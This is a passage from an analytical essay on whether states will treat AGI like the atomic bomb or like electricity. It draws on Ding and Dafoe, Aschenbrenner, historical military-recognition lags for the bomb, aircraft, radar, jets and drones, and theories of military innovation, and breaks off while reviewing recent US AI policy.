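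Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. A cumulative externality arises when early leaders gain experience and scale that latecomers struggle to match, as with aircraft engines. An infrastructure externality arises when the benefits spread to many other users, as with railways. A dependency externality arises when an enemy could cut off the supply. For example, Germany imported the nitrates for its explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, until the British blockade stopped the shipments in the First World War.

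Nuclear weapons may score low on this formula because states already fully control them. The formula measures how much an asset needs from the government beyond what firms and armed services already do, not how destructive it is. A high score also does not justify a takeover. Ding and Dafoe warn against assuming that a strategic asset calls for a government programme, since officials can waste more than the market would have.

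They themselves classify electricity and chips, and they consider the infrastructure externality the most important one for AI. The row for frontier models extends their reasoning.

| Asset | Main externality | Does the benefit stay national? | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1890–1920 | Infrastructure | Largely, since it depends on local engineers and industry | Train engineers, build networks |
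| Advanced chips | All three | Largely, since few factories can make them | Support production, find second suppliers, control exports |
| Frontier models | Infrastructure, plus the harm from theft | For the model itself, only while the weights stay secret | Spread the use, guard the weights |

Theft matters more for frontier models than for many weapons. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters which found that much of the knowledge needed to build them exists only within the organisations that do so, and a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints or kidnapping engineers. A rival that copies a model's weights needs much less of this kind of knowledge to run the model. This gives a state a strong reason to guard the weights, but isn't by itself a strong reason to run the lab.

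A government that separates itself from a commercial technology can fall behind, as the Pentagon did with software. By the mid-1980s, its weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants. It promoted its own standard, Ada, but commercial software advanced much more quickly. An official later admitted that the department would have done better to adopt almost any existing language. However, the budget of the office in charge of Ada peaked at $7 million, so Ada's failure is weak evidence about a crash programme with trillions to spend.

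Secrecy inside a government can also waste a lead. Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy shared nothing with its air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers on their way to a raid, but nobody sent fighters to intercept them.

### What electricity did for armies

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the same distinction to war. It argues that a general-purpose technology changes armies through many small uses and through better factories, and that the largest effects come late. They take time because the technology needs other inventions and new ways of working. Factory owners, for example, saved little energy when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but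 electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s.

Many people at the time expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that would bring peace by killing whole armies at the flip of a switch. In 1911, a magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would flash over hundreds of miles and destroy everything in their path. Instead, electricity mostly helped armies and navies to communicate, aim their guns and, later, detect aircraft by radar. It also powered the factories that supplied them. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War broke out and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

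This history should make us suspicious of confident predictions about AI wonder weapons. But experts have also missed real military uses of new technology. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and a leader in electrifying the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Forecasters could likewise overlook a weapon that AI makes possible.

Russia is Ding and Dafoe's most useful case for judging a state project. Before the First World War, the Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists, tested equipment and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. It still fell far behind Britain, because Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Germany read Russian messages and captured 100,000 men.

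Ding and Dafoe use submarines, which have few uses outside war, to test whether Russia struggled to electrify its army simply because it was poor or because its officers disliked new technology. Russia had 18 submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign boats. This is better evidence against the explanation about officers than against the one about poverty. A small group of specialists can build 18 good submarines even in a poor country, but electrifying an army takes skilled people throughout it, and a poor country has fewer of them whatever the technology. Even if poverty was the cause, military money did not make up for the lack of a strong civilian industry. The United States already has a strong civilian AI industry, so the Russian case is mainly a warning against a project that would shrink it.

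Ding and Dafoe think AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They acknowledge that newer technologies may spread faster. The date also depends on people having to do the adapting. An AGI could do much of the planning and retraining itself, so the estimate is a poor guide to a world that already has AGI.

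### Who gains when a technology spreads

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding extends the argument from armies to national power as a whole. He thinks the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely. This requires schools and training systems that produce many competent engineers, who matter more than a few brilliant inventors. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) explains that Ding rejects the theory that a country rises by dominating a few "leading sectors", the new industries that grow fastest.

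His cases come from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first by spreading machinery across many trades. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy. According to a review by Chang Che, quoted by Princeton University Press, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the key innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, the four industries credited with making the American economy the world's largest.

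*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews in which several scholars challenge the theory. David Kang thinks Japan never had a chance of catching up with the United States because it had far fewer people, but that China does because it has four times the American population. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent, while China's total is about 65 percent today. This is a good answer, because Japan came closer than China has so far and then fell back.

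Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that no politician plans decades ahead. Ding points to attempts to identify such technologies early from patents. He also counts the science and engineering workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act as the kind of long-term investment his theory calls for, provided the government carries them out in full. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a more serious problem. Ding doesn't specify beforehand which institutions will spread a technology well, so he risks calling institutions good only because the countries that had them succeeded. They also ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and can copy itself. If so, a country could spread AI widely with fewer of the engineers that Ding's theory depends on.

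Ding's practical conclusion conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. He thinks American officials worry too much about cutting-edge inventions leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students deprives the country of AI engineers it needs. Over several decades he may well be right. But none of the countries in his cases had any prospect of disarming its rival within a few years, before wide use of the technology could bring benefits. Aschenbrenner's argument is about a country that does have that prospect, so Ding's history can't refute it.

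### Electricity or the atomic bomb

Critics of Aschenbrenner reply that his premises fit electricity as well as they fit AI. Electricity was enormously powerful, it spread quickly, and every tank and missile factory needs it. Yet no government developed it through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. Governments also buy steel and computers from private firms. They can do this because they only have to protect the last steps of production. Someone who knows all about power stations and jet engines still can't build a B-2 stealth bomber without the right blueprints and engineers. Similarly, an army could buy a commercial model, add its own secret data and tools, and guard only what it added.

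The state was slightly more than a customer for electricity. According to Ding and Dafoe, the American government restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres during the First World War to keep the arms factories running. During the Second World War, its wartime research office directed work on one military use of electricity, spending $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to counter it. Neither step required the government to take over electrical research as a whole.

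In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The state developed it first, kept the weapons for itself and later let private companies build power stations. He also cites Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. He expects superintelligence to start as a military project and reach the civilian market once the danger has passed.

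Companies sold AI to the public before any government project existed, and Aschenbrenner expected it to earn large technology companies over $100 billion a year by about 2026. He could reply that the state would take over only the next generation of models and leave the older ones on sale, but the state would then have to replace much of the money that developers expected to earn from the new models. That may be why his project needs trillions from Congress.

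The Boeing example also weakens his argument. He notes that the B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, yet a private company built it. Neither expense nor military importance, then, explains why the state ran the bomb project itself. A better explanation is that nuclear fission had essentially one military use. Ding and Dafoe also point out that a country doesn't need a strong civilian nuclear industry to maintain a strong arsenal. The government could therefore keep fission under state control without giving up much. AI, by contrast, has many military uses and draws much of its talent and money from the civilian economy.

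Aschenbrenner's comparison is stronger if we ask how much someone has to add to the product to make a weapon. A country with plenty of electricity still has to invent radar. For an atomic bomb, the hard part is enriching the uranium, and a country that has enough of it has done most of the work. With AI, the hard part is training the model, and the software that sets it to work on a task is much easier to build. A superintelligence could also work out many of the remaining steps by itself. If so, protecting only those steps would fail, because anyone who stole the model could use it to recreate them.

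Someone who stole a model to build missiles or drones would still need factories and test ranges, so the comparison with electricity is fairly good for those weapons. It is much weaker for cyber attacks, because the model's output can itself be the weapon. The case for treating a model like enriched uranium is therefore strongest for attacks that need no manufacturing.

### Where the economic value will come from

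In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy. They are responding to the heads of AI labs, who tend to stress research and development. Dario Amodei, for example, lists five kinds of benefit in an essay on what AI could do for the world, and Erdil and Barnett count three of them as research, in biology, neuroscience and economics.

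Erdil and Barnett base part of their case on history. According to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, research and development has contributed only about 20 percent of the growth in labour productivity. They also say that most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning, such as acting independently, handling images and other kinds of input, and keeping track of a long project. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total.

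The 20 percent figure comes from a world in which human researchers are scarce, so we can't infer from it what would happen if their number suddenly grew a thousandfold. A lab could also gain a lot from automating only the programming in its research, long before an AI can do everything a researcher does. Still, Erdil and Barnett are probably right that automating ordinary work would be worth more money than automating research, because there is so much more of it.

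If Erdil and Barnett are right, a secret project with one user would forgo most of the economic benefit. It could still make military sense, because economic value is a poor guide to military value. The atomic bomb cost less than one bomber programme and changed war far more. Aschenbrenner can accept all their claims about the economy and still argue that a small share of AI's total value would be enough to decide a war.

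### When the product is also the weapon

A single model may well have both military and economic stakes. A bank wants a model that finds flaws in its software so that it can repair them, and an intelligence agency wants the same ability so that it can break into a foreign network. Anthropic's Mythos already fits this description.

Much depends on whether the developer can separate military from civilian uses. Boeing can do so easily because its airliners and stealth fighters are different machines. A lab could try something similar by selling a version that refuses to attack networks and giving the full version to the state. If users can easily bypass the refusals, or if removing the dangerous skill also ruins the useful one, the state has to choose between losing the civilian benefits and letting rivals buy the weapon. Keeping the model off the market also gains the state little once a foreign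 company sells one just as good.

Some observations would help to show which role matters more.

| What to watch | If AGI is mainly a weapon | If it is mainly a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys the best models | Governments, which pay to keep others out | Firms of every kind, with the armed forces as one customer |
| What officials classify | The models and the methods for training them | Military data, plans and specialised versions |
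| Where gains show first | Weapons tests and cyber operations | The output of ordinary firms, arms makers included |

An army's purchase of AI is almost no evidence that the state's stake in it is military rather than economic. It would be much stronger evidence if a government paid or ordered a developer to withhold a model that thousands of firms wanted. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use was mostly the kind that a customer has with a supplier.

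Classification is harder to interpret, because officials may classify a model after seeing it do something frightening, or simply because they classify most things. Classifying the training methods of models that have no special military version would be a stronger sign of a military stake, because it would mean officials see the general ability itself as the weapon.

In principle, the best of these tests is whether economic or military gains appear first. But companies advertise their productivity gains, while intelligence agencies hide successful break-ins, so outsiders would tend to see the economic gains first even if the military ones had come earlier. Large gains in ordinary firms are good evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology, but they can't show that it isn't also a weapon.

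## How long armed forces took to recognise earlier technologies

Aschenbrenner expects the national security establishment to recognise AGI's military stakes late and then act very fast, and he cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. To check this against history, we need a way to measure how long governments take to recognise a technology's military stakes.

The recognition lag is the time from the first credible warning or working demonstration of a technology to a state's large-scale commitment to it. Measuring it requires a historian to choose start and end points. The lag could start when an inventor writes to an official, when scientists show that the technology is possible, or when a machine first works. It could end when the government first replies, first pays for anything, or commits money and people on a scale that only makes sense if it believes in the weapon. A historian who measures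 from the earliest warning to the largest commitment can make a government look blind when a later start and an earlier end would make it look alert.

### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew how to produce one. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could break up an atom and release more than one neutron, each of those could break up another atom, and the process would multiply. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and wanted the government to keep it secret. Army researchers at Woolwich listened to his case on 27 September 1935. Coombes (1935), the War Office's director of artillery, then wrote to Szilard's representatives that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret".

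Measured from this letter, the lag would be more than six years, but the War Office's refusal was reasonable given what physicists knew. Szilard had offered a theory without a demonstration. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and he didn't know which element would sustain his reaction. The Admiralty did agree to keep the patent secret in 1936, but this required almost nothing of it.

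By early 1939 the warning was much more credible. Two chemists in Berlin had split uranium in December 1938, and on 3 March 1939 Szilard observed that the splitting atoms released neutrons. In recollections held by the UC San Diego Library, he says he was "quite mistaken" to assume that money would now be easy to find. That month, Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, told US Navy representatives that an explosive reaction might be possible. The Navy expressed interest and asked Fermi's group to keep it informed, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945. The Naval Submarine League recounts that naval scientists saw fission mainly as a way to power submarines. In July, the Naval Research Laboratory told Szilard that the rules on government contracts for services prevented an agreement with him.

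Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, who on 2 August signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be working on them. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the economist Alexander Sachs did not present the letter to Roosevelt until 11 October, because the president was busy with the war in Europe. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. A government committee on uranium met on 21 October and soon recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide.

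In February 1940, the Army and Navy provided $6,000 to buy these materials for Fermi and Szilard's experiments at Columbia. By November, the researchers had spent only about $3,200 of it. A year later, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, while one radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

Physics explains much of this delay. Fermi was trying to get a chain reaction from natural uranium and slow neutrons, which could generate power, but only in a pile far too big for an aircraft to carry. A bomb needed fast neutrons and a concentrated supply of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and nobody had enough of it to test. In 1939, Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In spring 1941, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* urged intensive work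 but described fission as unlikely to matter militarily within two years, and his committee expected no bomb before 1945. A second review that July promised no immediate applications. Officials who had read these reports had not yet received a clear recommendation from anyone in Washington to build a bomb.

A British committee, codenamed MAUD, changed this. In the text reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD report*, its members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". By July 1941, they had concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's war research, received a draft that month. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its actual plans, written by scientists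 whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted.

The same findings had no effect when the British sent them to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Briggs locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee, which the physicist Mark Oliphant discovered when he flew over in August to find out why nobody had replied.

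Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production. On 6 November, a third American review also found that a bomb was feasible and estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush's deputy, James Conant, announced an "all out" effort on 6 December, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt sent back his written approval on 19 January 1942.

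The committee met within ten days of 11 October 1939, the first $6,000 came after about four months, and the all-out effort began after almost 26 months. If the count starts in July 1941, when Bush received the British draft, the lag before the all-out effort falls to under five months.

Measured from a working demonstration, the lag is negative, because the all-out effort began a year before Fermi got his first self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942. In autumn 1941, he had reported to the uranium committee on k, the ratio of new neutrons to those already present. A chain reaction needs a k of at least 1, but his best graphite pile would have reached only about 0.87 even at unlimited size. At that ratio, 100 neutrons would produce 87, those 87 would produce 76, and the reaction would die out. Smyth recalls that nobody could say with certainty that a k of at least 1 was achievable.

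The end date is uncertain too because, as the Department of Energy puts it, "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project". In December 1941, Bush estimated that the next phase, mostly engineering plans and pilot plants, would cost $4 million or $5 million, which was much more than earlier spending but a tiny fraction of what followed. By May 1942, Conant was considering spending $500 million on five production methods at once. The Army put a general in charge of its side of the work that September, and Roosevelt approved the full plan for factories and weapons on 28 December 1942, more than 38 months after he heard Einstein's letter.

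This chronology supports Aschenbrenner's picture of a government that acts slowly at first and then quickly, but it gives less support to his idea of the trigger. He expects a frightening demonstration, whereas in 1941 a sober engineering estimate from former sceptics persuaded the US government to act. Fear of a German bomb also mattered a great deal, but officials had felt it since 1939 and had spent very little.

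The government also pursued the bomb without first establishing that it would win the war. Smyth records that Conant kept asking whether atomic bombs would be decisive or merely supplementary. If they were decisive, they deserved virtually unlimited effort, but nobody knew whether they would be. A government can therefore commit to AGI while still unsure whether AGI would bring a decisive military advantage.

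### Aeroplanes, radar, jets and drones

Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew on 17 December 1903. In 1904 they made 105 flights, the longest about three miles. In January 1905 they offered the US government either finished machines at a fixed price or all their knowledge and a licence, and suggested using the machines for scouting and carrying messages in wartime. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied, in correspondence published by Southern Methodist University, that it had received many requests for help in developing flying machines and would not pay for experiments, although the Wrights had not asked it to.

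The Wrights tried again that October. The board asked for a price, a delivery date and drawings, but the brothers first wanted to know what the machine would have to do. Although Wilbur had flown 24 miles on 5 October, the board decided on 24 October to take no further action until someone produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

The board had a reason to be wary. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*, the War Department had already spent $50,000 on a powered aeroplane by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution. It failed, crashing into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights didn't help their case either. They avoided publicity, and when a British officer visited them in 1904, they showed him photographs instead of a flight. Wilbur took the Army's refusal calmly, writing in *Wilbur Wright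 to Octave Chanute* that "we cannot reasonably object".

The Army issued a specification for a flying machine in December 1907 and signed a contract with the Wrights in February 1908. It eventually paid them $25,000, plus a $5,000 bonus for speed, according to *The Army's Specification No. 486* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The contract was for only one aeroplane, though historians often measure the lag to that point, about four years after the first flight. Congress made a large-scale commitment only in July 1917, three months after the United States entered the First World War, when it appropriated $640 million for military aviation. Measured to that appropriation, the lag was more than 13 years.

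Christian Hülsmeyer's radar is the weakest evidence that armed forces were slow to recognise a technology, although it looks the most damning. Hülsmeyer, a German engineer, built a device that sent out radio waves and detected their reflections from metal objects. He demonstrated it in Cologne in May 1904 and in Rotterdam harbour that June, where it responded every time a ship passed. British work on radar began in 1935, so armed forces appear to have ignored the invention for 31 years.

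Bauer (2004), in *Hülsmeyer's early radar commitments*, found a better explanation in a Dutch shipping company's archive. Hülsmeyer was selling his device mainly to shipping lines, to prevent collisions, and it could not yet measure distance. A later trial at the Hook of Holland failed. Bauer suspects the receiver, which could not be tuned to one signal and so would have picked up nearby radio stations as well. Colin, who compared the patent with the surviving apparatus, also concludes that Hülsmeyer never demonstrated the invention's value. The German navy's decision in 1916 is harder to excuse. It turned down an experimental set by two other inventors as unimportant to the war effort, according to NavWeaps' *German Naval Radar*.

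The British moved quickly once they had a convincing test. In February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt's team detected a bomber from the radio waves it reflected, and that December the Treasury approved money for the first five radar stations. The lag was ten months from that test, or 31 years if Hülsmeyer's 1904 device counts as radar in any military sense.

The jet engine falls in between. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry thought the idea impractical and let him publish it. Its doubts had some basis, since the engine needed metals and compressors that nobody could yet make, but the ministry would not pay even the £5 fee to renew the patent, and Whittle let it lapse in 1935. He ran an engine on the ground in April 1937, and in summer 1939 the ministry ordered one for flight.

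Small commercial drones came into military use without a developer offering them to armed forces. The Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom, a camera drone for hobbyists, in January 2013. Islamic State fighters in Iraq adapted such drones, and in October 2016 one that they had booby-trapped killed two Kurdish soldiers. The US Army's best-known response was to order its soldiers in August 2017 to stop using DJI products, for fear of security flaws. In August 2023, after Russia and Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years.

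| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Sachs presents Einstein's letter, October 1939 | First $6,000, February 1940 | 4 months |
| Atomic bomb | Sachs presents Einstein's letter, October 1939 | US all-out effort, December 1941 | Almost 26 months |
| Atomic bomb | Bush receives the British draft, July 1941 | US all-out effort, December 1941 | Under 5 months |
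| Atomic bomb | First chain reaction, December 1942 | US all-out effort, December 1941 | Minus 12 months |
| Aeroplane | First flight, December 1903 | US Army's first refusal, January 1905 | 13 months |
| Aeroplane | First flight, December 1903 | US Army contract, February 1908 | 4 years |
| Aeroplane | First flight, December 1903 | $640 million, July 1917 | 13½ years |
| Radar | Hülsmeyer's demonstration, May 1904 | British test, February 1935 | Almost 31 years |
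| Radar | British test, February 1935 | Money for five stations, December 1935 | 10 months |
| Jet engine | Whittle's patent application, January 1930 | Order for a flight engine, summer 1939 | 9½ years |
| Jet engine | First run, April 1937 | Order for a flight engine, summer 1939 | Just over 2 years |
| Small drones | Deadly attack in Iraq, October 2016 | Replicator, August 2023 | Almost 7 years |

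In the table, armed forces tended to move faster once they had evidence specific enough to plan around. The aeroplane and the drone fit this pattern poorly, because armed forces were slow to recognise them even though both already worked and an officer could have gone to see one. The lags can't be meaningfully averaged into a typical figure.

### When states believed too early

Armed forces also commit to technologies that don't work. In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. The shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor's radiation was so heavy that the aircraft would have struggled to take off. Engineers flew a working reactor aboard a converted bomber, but it never powered the aircraft. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after the United States had spent 15 years and about $1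 billion on it. By then, long-range missiles had removed much of the need for such a bomber.

The Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 1983, is closer to the present subject. DARPA spent about $1 billion over the next decade on chips, software and machine intelligence. It promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself across country, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. The programme produced useful advances in computing, especially in machines that run many processors at once, but nothing like the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. The Pentagon had recognised AI's military importance roughly 40 years before the technology could justify it.

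These failures change how we should judge the refusals. If, say, one in 50 inventors who offered the Army a flying machine in 1905 had one that flew, a board that refused them all would have been right 98 percent of the time. But the board was wrong to refuse even to look at the Wrights' machine, since a trip to Ohio would have cost far less than an aeroplane and the brothers had offered proof whenever the board wanted it.

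Early enthusiasm for a technology can also delay its later recognition, as the $50,000 spent on Langley's failed aircraft probably did for the Wrights. Officials who have paid for one failure are likely to demand more from the next inventor. If governments invested heavily in AGI and were disappointed, they might be slower to respond when a system finally did what the developers had promised.

### Three theories of military innovation

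Political scientists disagree about why armed forces change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argues that armed forces, like other large organisations, prefer familiar routines and rarely change much on their own. He says change comes when a growing foreign threat alarms civilian leaders and they intervene, often with help from dissenting officers. His main example is British air defence. The Air Staff preferred bombers, but as Germany rearmed, civilian ministers directed money towards fighters and radar.

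Stephen Rosen thinks civilians matter much less, at least in peacetime. He argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that a new way of fighting takes hold when respected senior officers back it and make it possible for younger officers to earn promotion by practising it. The US Navy did this with aircraft carriers. Admiral William Moffett built up a corps of naval aviators, and from 1926 the law reserved command of carriers for them. The process takes about a generation, because the young officers need time to become admirals. Rosen also disputes Posen's strongest example, arguing that the Royal Air Force had been developing its air defences since the First World War and that civilians only sped up the work.

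Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) is about who manages to adopt an innovation after someone has demonstrated it. He looks at how much the innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but don't require an army to reorganise completely, so rich states can adopt them fairly easily. Aircraft carriers require both money and years of practice, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but older militant groups with settled habits were slow to adopt it.

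Posen's theory explains the bomb best. Civilians started the American programme because they feared Germany, and ran it until the Army took over construction in 1942. The theory also fits the aeroplane. In 1905 the United States faced no serious threat and wasn't interested, while France was in dispute with Germany over Morocco. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* links that dispute to a contract that a French syndicate signed with the Wrights on 30 December 1905. The deal collapsed the following spring, as the crisis was ending. The theory is weaker on timing, because the German threat was obvious by 1940 but American spending on uranium barely rose until the British showed that a bomb was practical.

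Rosen's theory explains little about the bomb, because the bomb threatened nobody's career. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's side of the project, was an engineer who managed large construction projects, and the finished weapon went to existing bomber crews. The theory applies better to drones, because they compete with piloted aircraft for money and prestige, and the officers who command air forces have mostly been pilots. Horowitz's theory also fits drones well. Established habits can explain why rich armies were slower than Islamic State to use them, but cost can't, because drones are cheap.

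Posen's theory predicts that the White House or its equivalents abroad would recognise AGI's military importance first, after a scare about a rival, and that generals would follow. A Chinese model that clearly surpassed the American ones would probably do more to prompt that recognition than any number of domestic test results. This is fairly close to what Aschenbrenner expects. The theory also implies that recognition could fade if relations with the rival improve.

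On Rosen's account, the armed forces would need a generation to reorganise themselves around AGI, far longer than the few years Aschenbrenner allows. But a civilian agency could take over a lab without waiting for military officers to be promoted. Rosen's theory is therefore a reason to doubt that a state would use AGI well in war, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would take over AGI's development.

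Horowitz's theory is the strongest challenge to the argument. AGI is extremely expensive, which limits it to a few states, but the expertise and much of the money belong to companies. A government could fully recognise the stakes and still lack the people to run a frontier lab. It would be easier to leave the lab intact and control what it may sell and to whom than to take it over.

### Why AGI may not follow these cases

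A list of famous refusals makes armed forces look more foolish than they were. Historians remember the Wrights and Whittle because their machines worked, and have mostly forgotten the inventors whom officials were right to turn away. Quick acceptances also get less attention because they make duller stories. Britain set up a committee on armoured "landships" in February 1915 and ordered 100 tanks a year later, but people cite this example of foresight less often than the rejection of the Wrights.

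War, or the fear of it, also ended nearly every delay in the table. The bomb, British radar and the order for Whittle's flight engine all date from the years around the Second World War, and Congress approved $640 million for aircraft only after the United States entered the First. Replicator followed 18 months of full-scale fighting in Ukraine. A government at peace can put off an uncomfortable question for much longer, so recognising AGI's military importance may take longer than the bomb's 26 months. However, today's officials know what a nuclear race looks like, which nobody did in 1939, and some may act sooner because of it.

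The inventors of the earlier technologies were also more secretive. Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing, and the Wrights hid their machine from possible buyers. AI companies, by contrast, advertise how powerful their products are and sell them to the public. Officials can hardly miss these claims, but they have good reason to discount them because they come from people who are raising money. The Army's board had the same problem in 1905, when it received more claims about flying machines than it was willing to check. An independent test by people with nothing to sell, like the members of the MAUD committee, would be more convincing than another announcement from a lab.

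Government spending is also a poorer sign of commitment for AGI than it was for the bomb. No company would have built uranium plants on the scale the bomb required without the government, so federal spending reflected how seriously officials took the idea. Private investors already pay for frontier AI, so a state that recognised its military stakes could act on them while spending almost nothing, by ordering a developer to stop selling a model or to hand it over.

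The starting date is also harder to fix for AI. Flight and nuclear energy had clear firsts in the Wrights' flight and Fermi's chain reaction, but AI systems improve from one version to the next, so people can disagree about which was the first credible warning. Some would date it from a chatbot in 2022, others from the first model that could break into networks by itself. Anyone using these lags to project a date for AGI has to choose a starting point.

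## Testing whether governments have recognised the stakes

The argument's second premise is that governments recognise that AGI could decide wars. Outsiders can't see what officials believe, so a test of this premise has to rely on what they say and do. Actions that would harm officials' interests if they didn't hold this belief deserve more weight.

### Four grades of evidence

From weakest to strongest, the grades are:

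1. Statements, such as speeches, reports and strategies. They cost almost nothing, and officials make them about many technologies.
2. Organisation and money, such as new offices, staff and budgets. These use up resources that other programmes wanted.
3. Privileged access to unreleased systems. Officials test or use a model before the public can, which suggests that they care what the newest models can do.
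4. Coercive acts. The government makes a developer do something against its will, such as withholding a model or handing it over, and accepts the lawsuits and lost business that follow.

A government's action is strong evidence that it believes AGI could decide wars if a government without that belief would be unlikely to take it. Suppose, with invented figures, that we start with a 20 percent chance that a government holds this belief. If 90 percent of governments that held it would set up a task force, but so would 60 percent of governments that saw AI only as a big industry, news of a task force raises the chance to just 27 percent. If 40 percent of the believers would force a lab to withhold a model, against 4 percent of the others, news of such an order raises the chance from 20 percent to about 71 percent. If no order comes, the chance drops only to about 14 percent, because most believers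 would not have issued one either.

The grades show how serious officials are, but not what they are serious about. A law that makes chatbots check children's ages is coercive but has nothing to do with war. So for each act, we also have to ask why officials did it.

### What American officials have said

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest official call for an AGI programme. The commission, a bipartisan advisory panel, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies they need, so that suppliers would fill their orders first.

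Despite its name, the proposed programme differs from the Manhattan Project in that the companies would stay private and take public money. It would be a takeover only if the contracts also let officials direct the research. The proposal was only advice, and Congress did not create the programme. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it took the much smaller step of ordering the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

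By September 2026 the official language was much grander. On the 29th, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so the change of name alone is not evidence that the government has recognised AGI's military stakes. Trump said he changed the term because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He had polled his social media followers on whether they preferred "super" or "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 chose "super", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order also gave his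 science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came closer to the premise that day. The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* reports that, after executives met Trump at the White House, Clayton said there was a consensus that American leadership in AI was "the most important thing for national security". It is still unclear whether he thinks AI could disarm a nuclear power or only that a country with a weak AI industry will end up poorer and less well armed.

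### New offices and a voluntary accord

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (The White House, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Trump's order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission uses AI for research in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear energy, and does not try to build AGI.

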